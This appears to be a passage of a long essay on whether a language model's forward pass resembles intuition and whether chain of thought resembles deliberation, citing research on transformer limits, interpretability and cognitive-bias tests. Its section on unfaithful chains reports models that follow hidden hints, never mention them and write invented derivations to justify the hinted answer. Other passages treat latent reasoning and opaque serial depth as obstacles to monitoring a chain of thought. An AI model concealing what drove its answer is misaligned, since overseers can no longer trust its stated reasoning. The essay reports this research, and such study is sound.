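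But iterative inference isn't always Type 2 processing, as vision shows. People can recognise many objects within about 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth in the brain. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid Predictive Coding*, propose that the first sweep of activity through the visual system is an amortised guess, which later activity refines iteratively. In their simulated network, the fast route learns from the refined answers, and familiar images need less refinement. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) calls this a dual-process view. By Evans and Stanovich's definition, however, both stages would be Type 1, because people don't use working memory to refine what they see.

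Cognitive decoupling is also missing. People can reason from a supposition they already disbelieve. The provisional guess that Newton's method keeps and later discards is a little like a supposition, but it is always the program's best estimate so far. A programmer could add decoupling by running the inference on an altered copy of the problem and storing the original elsewhere. The decoupling would then come from the separate storage, which the distinction between amortised and iterative inference doesn't require.

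The account also assumes that goals are already set. In every example above, somebody chose in advance what counted as a good answer, whether that was a high value of *L*, a win at Go or a correct total. A more elaborate version could weigh time against accuracy and so explain when a person stops thinking, as a threshold does, but it would still need a fixed standard for weighing them. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes is objecting to such a standard, and more computation using the same standard wouldn't settle the objection.

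## Whether a single forward pass is like intuition

A language model that answers in one forward pass relies on what training has put into its weights, much as people's quick answers often rely on earlier practice. People who use the popular analogy with System 1 go further and treat the pass itself as a kind of intuition.

There is a decent case that a single forward pass is like intuition. The number of layers is fixed, so a model can't use more computation in a pass for a difficult question, just as a student can't recognise a teacher by trying harder. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer can't send a mistake back to earlier ones for correction. Training also makes common continuations probable, so a model that can't work through intermediate steps tends to produce whatever usually follows similar text, as people arguably do when they answer "10 cents"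 to the bat-and-ball problem.

These similarities mostly concern what a forward pass lacks. They would be stronger evidence that a single pass is like intuition if it also performed only one-step association, which researchers can now check.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Computer scientists have proved theorems about the limit on layers by comparing the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with a *circuit* made of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half of them are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The *depth* of a circuit is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another.

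The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth, regardless of input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the number of gates may grow with the input, but only polynomially (as *n*² or *n*³, for example, but not 2ⁿ). A TC⁰ circuit can therefore perform more operations in parallel as the input grows, but only a fixed number in sequence.

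William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. Each layer corresponds to a few levels of gates in a circuit, and the number of layers doesn't depend on the input. Their proof assumes that the model's numbers have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond anything practical. The limit comes from processing all the positions in a text in parallel, which makes it feasible to train transformers on a massive scale. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any equally parallel architecture to have similar restrictions.

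One task this probably excludes is working out the final order of five coloured cups in a row after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and third cups" or "move the last cup to the front". Computer scientists widely believe that this task is outside TC⁰, although the four-cup version is inside it for algebraic reasons. Without a chain of thought, a model has to get from the whole list to the final order within its layers. With one, it can write down the order after every instruction, so each step requires only the latest order and the next instruction. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer can solve the task this way, using a number of written steps proportional to the length of the list.

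*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a model gains from different amounts of intermediate text. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | For *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to *n* | About 1,000 | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, such as the 120 orders of five cups |
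| Any polynomial in *n* | A million for *n*² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the last two rows, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each new token records one step of the machine, and later passes use these records to retrieve what the machine last wrote at a given place. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) have since proved, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, that allowing more steps continues to expand the set of problems a transformer can solve. For any *ε* > 0, a transformer can solve some problems with *r*^(1+*ε*) steps but not with *r*, provided that *r* is at least the length of the input.

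The claim that a single pass can't solve the cup problem is a conjecture, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length. A model could combine the cup instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 instructions. If each round used two layers, a model with 80 layers could in principle handle 2⁴⁰ instructions, or about a trillion. The theory therefore doesn't explain why a model might fail on a list of 20.

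It also doesn't explain some well-known failures. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorems don't prevent a model from working out 34 times 27 in one pass. Deciding which of two letters appeared more often is even easier for these circuits, because a single majority gate can do it. Yet in the experiments by Xue and colleagues, models that answered this question directly did little or no better than chance, because training hadn't given them a good way to do it in one pass.

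For actual models, the number of consecutive steps in a pass is limited but not small. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest sequence of simple operations, each dependent on the one before, that a model can complete without going through anything people can read. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, this is at most

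11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*,

where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. That comes to 11,662 at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20 operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a related measure and find that it has grown slowly in open-weight models in recent years, mostly in line with the number of layers.

### What models do within a pass

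In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses these steps. They replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy made of *features*, which are internal patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how these features influenced each other, then suppressed or strengthened the same features in the original model to see whether its output changed as expected.

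In one example, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model output "Sacramento", which showed that it used the state as an intermediate step. The model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so both two-step inference and association contributed to the answer.

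The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. When the researchers planted a different word at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The plan formed in the pass at the line break, and it could guide later passes because they can use internal results from earlier positions as well as the text.

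To add 36 and 59, the model used two parallel paths. One estimated that the total was somewhere near 92, while the other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. (Whether written reasoning reflects the underlying computation is a separate problem.)

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose these examples from the successes. The examples still show that one pass can contain inference, planning and a division of labour. A pass can therefore be more than a single association, but it could still be like intuition. Vision also takes many stages, and rhymes often occur to people without their trying. On Evans and Stanovich's definition, the comparison depends on whether any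 of this requires a working memory.

### A possible working memory inside the pass

Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, comes close to testing this. It borrows from global workspace theory, in which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of someone who is aware of an image that pops into their head but not of the circuits adjusting their posture.

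The researchers looked for internal patterns that, on average across many texts, make a model more likely to produce a particular word now or later. They call the part of the internal state made up of these patterns the *J-space*. Only about 25 patterns are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. The patterns often correspond to words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space, and replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

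The steps can also appear in order. Before Claude Opus 4.5 had written anything in response to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the J-space, followed by 42 a few layers later and 49 near the end.

One experiment tested which tasks depend on the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked the model to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

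A second experiment used passages with lines of a fixed width. The model could break its own lines at about the right place without any numbers appearing in the J-space, and altering numbers there didn't change where the lines broke. When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, it answered 46, and numbers in the forties appeared in the J-space. Replacing these with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. The model had the same information in both tasks but used the J-space only when it had to report the number or reason with it.

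The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, over a range of layers. At the heaviest setting, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right but judged sentiment and grammar about as well as before. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Psychologists look for this pattern when they give people dots to memorise. It's the best evidence so far that something like the division between Type 1 and Type 2 processing exists within a single forward pass, whereas the popular mapping treats the whole pass as Type 1.

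There are reasons for caution. Any kind of damage may impair answers to two-step questions more than judgments of sentiment, although the Spanish experiment largely avoids this problem because it replaces one specific piece of information. The method finds patterns by their connection to words, so it isn't surprising that tasks with verbal answers depend on them. The study's suggested definition of a model's automatic tasks, as those that don't need the J-space, would make it true by definition that automatic tasks can do without it. Human working memory also keeps its contents for seconds while a person acts on them repeatedly, whereas a single forward pass reads from the J-space as it moves through the layers and never returns to an earlier layer.

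### How hard a problem fits into one pass

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has measured how well models do maths when they have to answer immediately. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to solve problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. In December 2025, Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and found that time horizons had been doubling every nine months. If that trend has continued, the best models should now have a time horizon of eight or nine minutes. The human times are rough, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American school maths competition, would need.

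Performance with written reasoning and tools has improved faster. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the time horizon of the leading models on its own tasks has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Over two years, that rate would multiply the horizon by nearly 50, compared with about 6 for maths without written reasoning. The gap is large, although the two sets of tasks are too different for a precise comparison.

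A person who spends three and a half minutes on a maths problem is using working memory. So a model can do in one pass some of what people can do only by deliberating, yet it can fail to count letters that a child could count. The problems a model solves easily in one pass are not the same as those a person solves intuitively, though the two sets may overlap.

Greenblatt also found, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, that recent models do better at maths when the prompt repeats the problem several times or when meaningless filler comes before the answer. The extra tokens contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. A 100-token problem repeated five times gives it 500 positions. The number of layers is fixed, but the total amount of computation grows with the length of the text, so the common argument that a pass resembles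 intuition because its computation is fixed needs correcting.

### Models that reason without words

Some newer designs remove the limit on consecutive steps too. A *looped* model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. With 20 layers and four loops, it has the depth of an 80-layer model but about a quarter of the weights, and it can run more loops on harder questions. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) describes several variants, including small puzzle-solving networks that repeatedly revise a hidden state and their current answer, and models that stop once their internal state has settled.

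Researchers can also convert an existing model. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) converted OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, by dividing its layers into an input section, a core to repeat and an output section. It then continued training the model with a random number of loops at each step, so the core learned to work at different depths.

Looping takes a lot of computation, however. *Solve the Loop* (2026) cites a looped model that took about as much computation to train as an ordinary model ten times its size. It also says models that reason internally are still fragile and hard to train.

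In a *latent* chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token after each pass, so it can take many steps without producing readable text. In 300 such steps, a model as deep as Gemma 3 27B could perform about 3.5 million consecutive operations, compared with fewer than 12,000 in a single pass. This concerns safety researchers such as Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who want to be able to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

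It isn't always clear whether people can read a model's intermediate steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a rough version of a stretch of text and revises it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its hidden depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret the intermediate versions, and 1.1 times if they can.

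A looped model can take as many steps over one token as an ordinary model takes over a paragraph of reasoning, so anyone who defends the popular mapping has to choose between two definitions. They can define System 1 as whatever happens before the next token, but then "intuition" can be arbitrarily long and complicated. Or they can define System 2 as many consecutive steps, in which case the looped model has it without a chain of thought. The second option sounds better, since people can also deliberate silently, but taking many steps isn't enough for Type 2 processing.

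Looping may often be closer to refining a guess than to working through an argument. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many of the models they studied, each layer in the loop settled into a state that barely changed from one round to the next. The loops also tended to repeat the stages that an ordinary model goes through once. Newton's method settles in the same way once it has found a square root, whereas someone multiplying 34 by 27 has to work out a different result at each step.

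### Which parts of the comparison hold

A forward pass is autonomous in the sense that matters for Type 1 processing, since it runs to the end once it starts. But a chain of thought consists entirely of forward passes, each equally autonomous, so autonomy can't be a reason to call an immediate answer intuitive but not a reasoned one.

A forward pass that produces one token in a longer calculation is a lot like one automatic step in a person's multiplication, such as recalling 10 times 24. It's less like a whole intuitive judgment, which may be why treating every direct answer as a hunch doesn't work very well.

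The claim that a pass can't go back over its work also holds for ordinary transformers, but not for looped models. Later layers in an ordinary transformer can still refine what earlier ones produced. Common patterns in the training data influence a pass but don't fully determine its output. In the Dallas example, the model used the shortcut but also worked out the state.

The comparison is weakest on the other defining feature of Type 1 processing, independence from working memory. If the J-space counts as a working memory, some immediate answers depend on working memory and others don't, so a single pass can't be Type 1 as a whole. If it doesn't count, because it lasts for only part of a pass, the comparison holds, but researchers would need another explanation for why disrupting the J-space damages reasoning so selectively.

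Cognitive decoupling is harder to find inside a pass. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 worked out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space without affecting the copied words. The model kept the calculation separate from what it was writing, much as a person might repeat a phone number while looking for a pen, but it didn't have to suppose anything it had reason to think false.

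## Whether chain of thought is like deliberation

There is now little doubt that long machine reasoning works. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checkers had verified every step.

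We can't tell from that success what kind of process produced the proof. A pocket calculator is better than people at long multiplication, but nobody thinks it deliberates.

### What the written steps do

The popular comparison of chain of thought to deliberation has some obvious support. The written text holds intermediate results, as working memory does for a person. The steps are serial, since each pass of the model can only use text that already exists. Models also drop approaches that fail. For example, in August 2026 an unreleased Claude model raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie where the Riemann hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model first tried 650 ideas that failed.

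Researchers can test the comparison with working memory by cutting short or corrupting a model's chain of thought, much as psychologists burden people's working memory. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did both to a large model on eight multiple-choice tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. The researchers had another model change the 24% to 20% partway through the chain. The original model continued, got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

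The model didn't always depend on its chain this much. When the researchers cut chains short and asked for an answer, they found that reasoning had changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra test but less than 10% of the time on three science tests. The model could already answer most of the science questions without a chain. It scored 96% on the easiest science test with or without one, whereas a chain raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. On a test of logical reasoning, the chain affected answers more than on any test except algebra, but it improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

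Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the role of difficulty more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the model then got the answer wrong.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
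| General knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The rows aren't quite comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the maths problems and inserted false claims in the others. When they altered only numbers, Gemma's error rate still rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. Their automatic scoring probably exaggerated the errors on hard reasoning, where two human annotators put Gemma's error rate at 24% in a random sample and the automatic scoring put it at 44%. The 24% rate was still higher than on the easier tests.

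This is roughly what one would expect if the text served as working memory, because damage to working memory mostly harms performance on problems that need it. Early changes also did more harm than late ones, as expected if later steps build on earlier ones. However, a false step misleads the model rather than just taking up room in its memory, as a pattern of dots does in a person's. The three models were also small, and DeepSeek's, the only one with special training in reasoning, was much harder to mislead.

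### Suppositions and first guesses

Type 2 processing requires cognitive decoupling as well as working memory. Models write text that looks like decoupling. In the bat-and-ball problem, a model might try 10 cents as the price of the ball and then reject it. In a proof by contradiction, it maintains a false assumption for longer in order to refute it. A model that treated such assumptions as facts would soon produce nonsense.

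The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Lean rejects any step that uses an assumption where it no longer applies. A verified proof therefore shows that the model and the checker together keep suppositions separate from established results, but not how well the model does so alone.

Jia and Mu's experiment gives some reason to doubt that the model alone deliberates. The altered step conflicts with other information in the text, so a careful reasoner would check it. On hard arithmetic, Gemma mostly continued as if the step were correct. This resembles serial associative cognition, in which a person never looks past their first mental model of a problem. The test is harsh, though, since many people would also trust a wrong figure in their own handwriting.

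Sometimes a model instead explicitly corrects the error. Estimates of how often this happens are unreliable. Jia and Mu used a language model to classify Gemma's responses. Among those where the final answer stayed correct, it classified between 4% and 89% as silently ignoring the altered step, depending on the instructions it was given.

The chains that Lanham and colleagues collected averaged four sentences, which leaves little room for alternatives. By contrast, a run that discards 650 ideas can't be serial associative cognition as Stanovich defines it. But discarding a failed idea doesn't require decoupling, since Newton's method discards guesses without it. A chain is better evidence of decoupling if it draws out the consequences of a supposition, rejects the supposition and still answers correctly from the original facts. Only some chains do this, so a chain alone doesn't establish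 Type 2 processing.

### Chains that leave out what drove the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately records how the model reached its answer, as people often assume it does. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the chains never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whatever answer the model gave.

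Models trained to reason at length still often leave out what influenced their answers. In 2025 Anthropic added hints such as "the answer is C" to questions and looked at cases in which the hint affected the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic and ended in 4. Analysis of its internal workings indicated that the hint had produced the answer and that the written steps had little effect.

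A chain of thought can also contain mistakes that don't affect the answer. One model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 a few lines later without noting the change. The 13 must have come from a computation that the chain didn't show. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it added 36 and 59, but it had actually used a different method.

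More recent results are less discouraging for hints that take some work to use. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models on hints hidden behind puzzles, such as a long multiplication or a set of logical constraints. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it was at most 30% for every combination of model and puzzle type, even for puzzles that a model could solve without writing anything. The figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, and nobody had told the models to hide their reasoning, but the result suggests that omissions are most common when there is little work to write down.

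These findings are a serious problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. They are less damaging to the comparison with deliberation, because a process may be useful even if the account of it is poor. A student who glances at a neighbour's exam paper and then works through the problem might not mention the glance either.

People's explanations are also often made up afterwards. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites patients whose brain hemispheres no longer communicate. If the right hemisphere prompts an action, the patient, who speaks using the left, immediately invents a plausible reason and is entirely confident in it. The paper also cites a 2007 study of moral judgment in which a load on working memory removed people's rationalisations but left their judgments unchanged, so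 people needed working memory to justify their judgments but not to make them.

*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the view of the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber that human reason evolved to produce and evaluate arguments meant to persuade others, not to find the truth alone. Mercier and Sperber also reject the idea of a second system that supervises intuition. They regard reasoning as intuitive inference about reasons.

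If they are right, a chain that argues for a hinted answer resembles rationalisation, a common kind of human reasoning and a form of Type 2 processing in dual-process terms. But defending the popular mapping this way removes much of its appeal. People usually call chain of thought System 2 because they expect it to correct the model's first answer, and rationalisation protects that answer instead.

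Mercier and Sperber's account also includes evaluation, which Chuma and colleagues think language models lack. They compare a model to a sophist, who produces conviction without knowledge. The comparison seems too strong for models that sometimes catch their own mistakes. It fits the Riemann proof better, since a separate program decided which arguments were valid.

### Gains from dots and from the wrong maze

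Another objection is that a chain of thought may improve the answer through its length rather than its content, since any extra token gives the model another position at which to compute.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this can happen. They trained small four-layer models to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each column's sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three qualify, because the tens digits add up to 10 and so do the units. With 12 numbers there are 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. A model can therefore add one pair at each extra position and then check whether a third number brings any of those sums to zero.

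With only dots in the extra positions before the answer, the models reached 100% accuracy. Without the dots they failed, even after five times as many training steps. The models learned to use the dots only when their training included written-out sums of pairs. Training on chains in which each step depended on earlier results did not teach them to do this.

Dots let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't contain a written result for the next step to use. When people deliberate by multiplying by hand or working through a supposition, what they do next usually depends on what they have just found. A model that gains from dots is using more computation without building on earlier written results in this way.

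Extra computation also does not explain why ordinary chains originally worked. When Lanham and colleagues replaced the chains with dots, accuracy did not improve on any of their eight tests and fell slightly on some. Rewording the chains made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the benefit came from their ordinary meaning rather than a code in the phrasing. Greenblatt has since found that recent models gain from filler tokens on maths problems, so part of the benefit of a chain may now come from the extra token positions.

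Subbarao Kambhampati's group tested the importance of content differently, by training models to find paths through mazes. The training examples in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) include a record of the steps taken by A\*, a standard search method. For each square it might explore, A\* adds the distance travelled to get there to an estimate of the distance remaining, and it explores the square with the lowest total first. A model trained on these examples writes out its own search before it gives a path.

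The group then paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. In *Position* (2025), which argues against describing intermediate tokens as thoughts, they report that accuracy stayed high when the training records were all correct or all swapped, and fell only when the two kinds were mixed. They suggest that a consistent pattern may matter more than what the tokens mean.

The result shows that a model can do well after training on intermediate text that is irrelevant to the problem. So writing out a search and then solving the maze isn't evidence that the model used the search. This doesn't mean that chains are always irrelevant, because the altered arithmetic shows that a model trained on useful steps can come to rely on them. A model trained on swapped records may instead learn to ignore their content. The maze experiment intervenes during training, and the arithmetic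 experiment intervenes while the model is answering.

*Position* also argues that most reinforcement learning gives reasoning models no direct incentive to write valid steps, because it rewards a correct final answer and ignores the text before it. This is true, but when a model can't solve a problem without intermediate results, valid steps will tend to earn more reward. The argument is stronger for easy problems, where the model would answer correctly whatever the chain contained.

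### When thinking makes people and models worse

If chain of thought resembles deliberation, it should worsen performance on some of the same tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks that people do worse on when they think verbally, and gave them to language models, some of which could also process images. They expected chain of thought to reduce performance only where people and models had the same limitation. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, which was tested on all six tasks.

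| Task | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether letter strings follow a hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognising a face among five similar ones | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels when a rule has exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting that two statements are inconsistent | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging when tilted cups will spill | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four apartments | 47% to 80% | 45% to 87% |

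In the grammar task, a model saw 15 strings from an artificial grammar and had to decide whether a new string came from the same grammar. People can often do this without being able to state the rule, and trying to put it into words can make them less accurate. Most of the models also did worse with chain of thought. The largest reported drop, 36.3 points, is from GPT-4o's 94.0% on a subset of the problems to the 57.7% scored by OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Because that compares two different models, the 23-point drop within GPT-4o is a fairer measure of the effect.

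Words describe faces poorly. All the candidates in each set had the same hair, eye colour and other listed features, so a verbal description couldn't distinguish them. In the third task, models had to learn labels for ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could memorise the label for each colour. GPT-4o usually did this within three rounds when it answered directly. With a chain of thought, it kept returning to the imperfect rule, even though the correct answers from earlier rounds were in the conversation.

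The other three tasks had different results, for various reasons. People become worse at noticing an inconsistency between two statements after they try to explain how both could be true. Most of the models scored close to chance without a chain of thought, so they had little accuracy to lose, and a chain helped several of them with the logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model without a chain, got slightly worse on two of the three sets of statements.

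People judge the cups better when they imagine tilting them than when they reason in words. A model has never handled cups, so it has no intuition about them that reasoning could disrupt. No model's performance changed significantly.

The original apartment task overloaded people's memory by showing them 48 statements about four apartments for one second each. Those who then deliberated chose worse than those who were distracted. Models had all the information available, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points with chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but mainly because it often failed to give an answer. The text available to a model is therefore a working memory without the tight limit that explains much of human deliberation.

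Liu and colleagues call the results on these three tasks mixed, and say that people and models don't have perfectly parallel cognitive processes. The experiments support a more modest resemblance, which is that verbal reasoning in both people and models favours what is easy to put into words and rules that are simple to state. The theory is also rather hard to refute, since a researcher can explain a failed prediction by finding some limitation that people and models don't share. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drops may be quite different in current ones.

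### One mechanism and chains of different lengths

Fast and slow thinking may be the same process, in people as well as in models. Leibo and colleagues propose that people have something like a language model in their brains, which generates behaviour by completing patterns. On their account, answers such as "10 cents" come from a short chain of thought or none at all, and deliberation is a long chain from the same network. They credit a similar idea to William Cunningham and Philip Zelazo, who suggested in 2007 that quick and considered social judgments use the same neural weights and differ in how much time or reflection goes into them.

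The theory explains many of the findings that dual-process theorists rely on. A memory load hurts deliberation because rehearsing digits keeps interrupting the chain, whereas a short chain is over before this matters. With repetition, steps that once needed a chain become part of the network's weights, so a practised person can answer correctly at once. People sense a conflict when the network gives substantial probability to more than one continuation. One measure of this is entropy,

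*H* = −∑ *p* log₂ *p*.

*H* is 0.29 bits if "10 cents" has a probability of 95% and "5 cents" has 5%, and 1 bit if they are equally likely. Like De Neys's measure of uncertainty, *H* is highest when the candidates are evenly matched. Leibo and colleagues describe deliberation as a learned habit for resolving that uncertainty.

They also explain why longer thought can increase bias. They imagine a supporter of gun control who sees figures on crime in cities with and without a gun ban. Crime fell in a larger number of the cities with a ban, but in a larger proportion of the cities without one. The supporter calculates the proportions, dislikes the result and keeps thinking until he or she finds a reason to reject it. Better numerical skills can make this easier.

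The view is similar to Kruglanski's unimodel and to the evidence-accumulation models in which one distorted signal drives both quick and slow answers. It is also related to Mercier and Sperber's account, in which reasoning is a use of intuition. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found something similar in language models. It compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning switched on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. When judging sources, the models responded to how methodical a source sounded but treated specious numbers much like plausible ones. Reasoning didn't correct this in any of the four. A dual-process theorist could answer that deliberation can't supply mindware a person lacks, so the result is compatible with both views.

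For language models, the single-mechanism view is literally true in one respect, because the same network produces every token. But as a theory of the difference between fast and slow thinking, it overemphasizes length. A row of dots lengthens the text before an answer without adding any steps, and a long chain may have no effect on the answer to an easy question. The algebra chains that determined most of their answers were only a few sentences long. These cases differ in how much the answer depends on intermediate results.

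Evans and Stanovich define Type 2 processing partly by its need for working memory. One network can need working memory for some problems and not for others, so having a single mechanism doesn't rule out two types of processing. Decoupling, which means keeping suppositions separate from beliefs, is harder to reduce to a longer chain of thought. A false supposition adds text just as a true statement does, and the network still has to treat the two differently when it answers.

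## Tests of intuitive and deliberate answering in language models

Most experiments that separate intuition from deliberation in people need only questions and answers, so researchers can also run them on language models. Early results seemed to support the popular mapping, but newer models mostly don't make the mistakes it predicts.

### The rise and disappearance of lure answers

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, wrote 150 new problems of the three types in the Cognitive Reflection Test, because the models' training data probably contained the original problems. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days, but the intuitive answer is 30. They gave the problems to 455 people and ten OpenAI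 models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4.

| | Correct | Lure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The earliest models mostly gave useless answers such as "a lot". Lure answers became common only once the models could follow the problem, and the largest GPT-3 models gave them more often than people did. ChatGPT-4 never gave one. (Reese put its accuracy with reasoning at nearly 80%, but the paper has 96%.)

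The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working before answering, which the older models didn't. When the researchers told davinci-003 to use algebra, its lure answers fell from 80% to 29%, but its correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, while other mistakes rose from 15% to 43%. The working therefore helped the model avoid the lure more than it helped it find the correct answer.

The results so far fit the popular mapping. But the researchers also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, while ChatGPT-4's fell from 95% to 88%, and lures made up 10% of its answers. Both models still did much better than people, who could think for as long as they liked.

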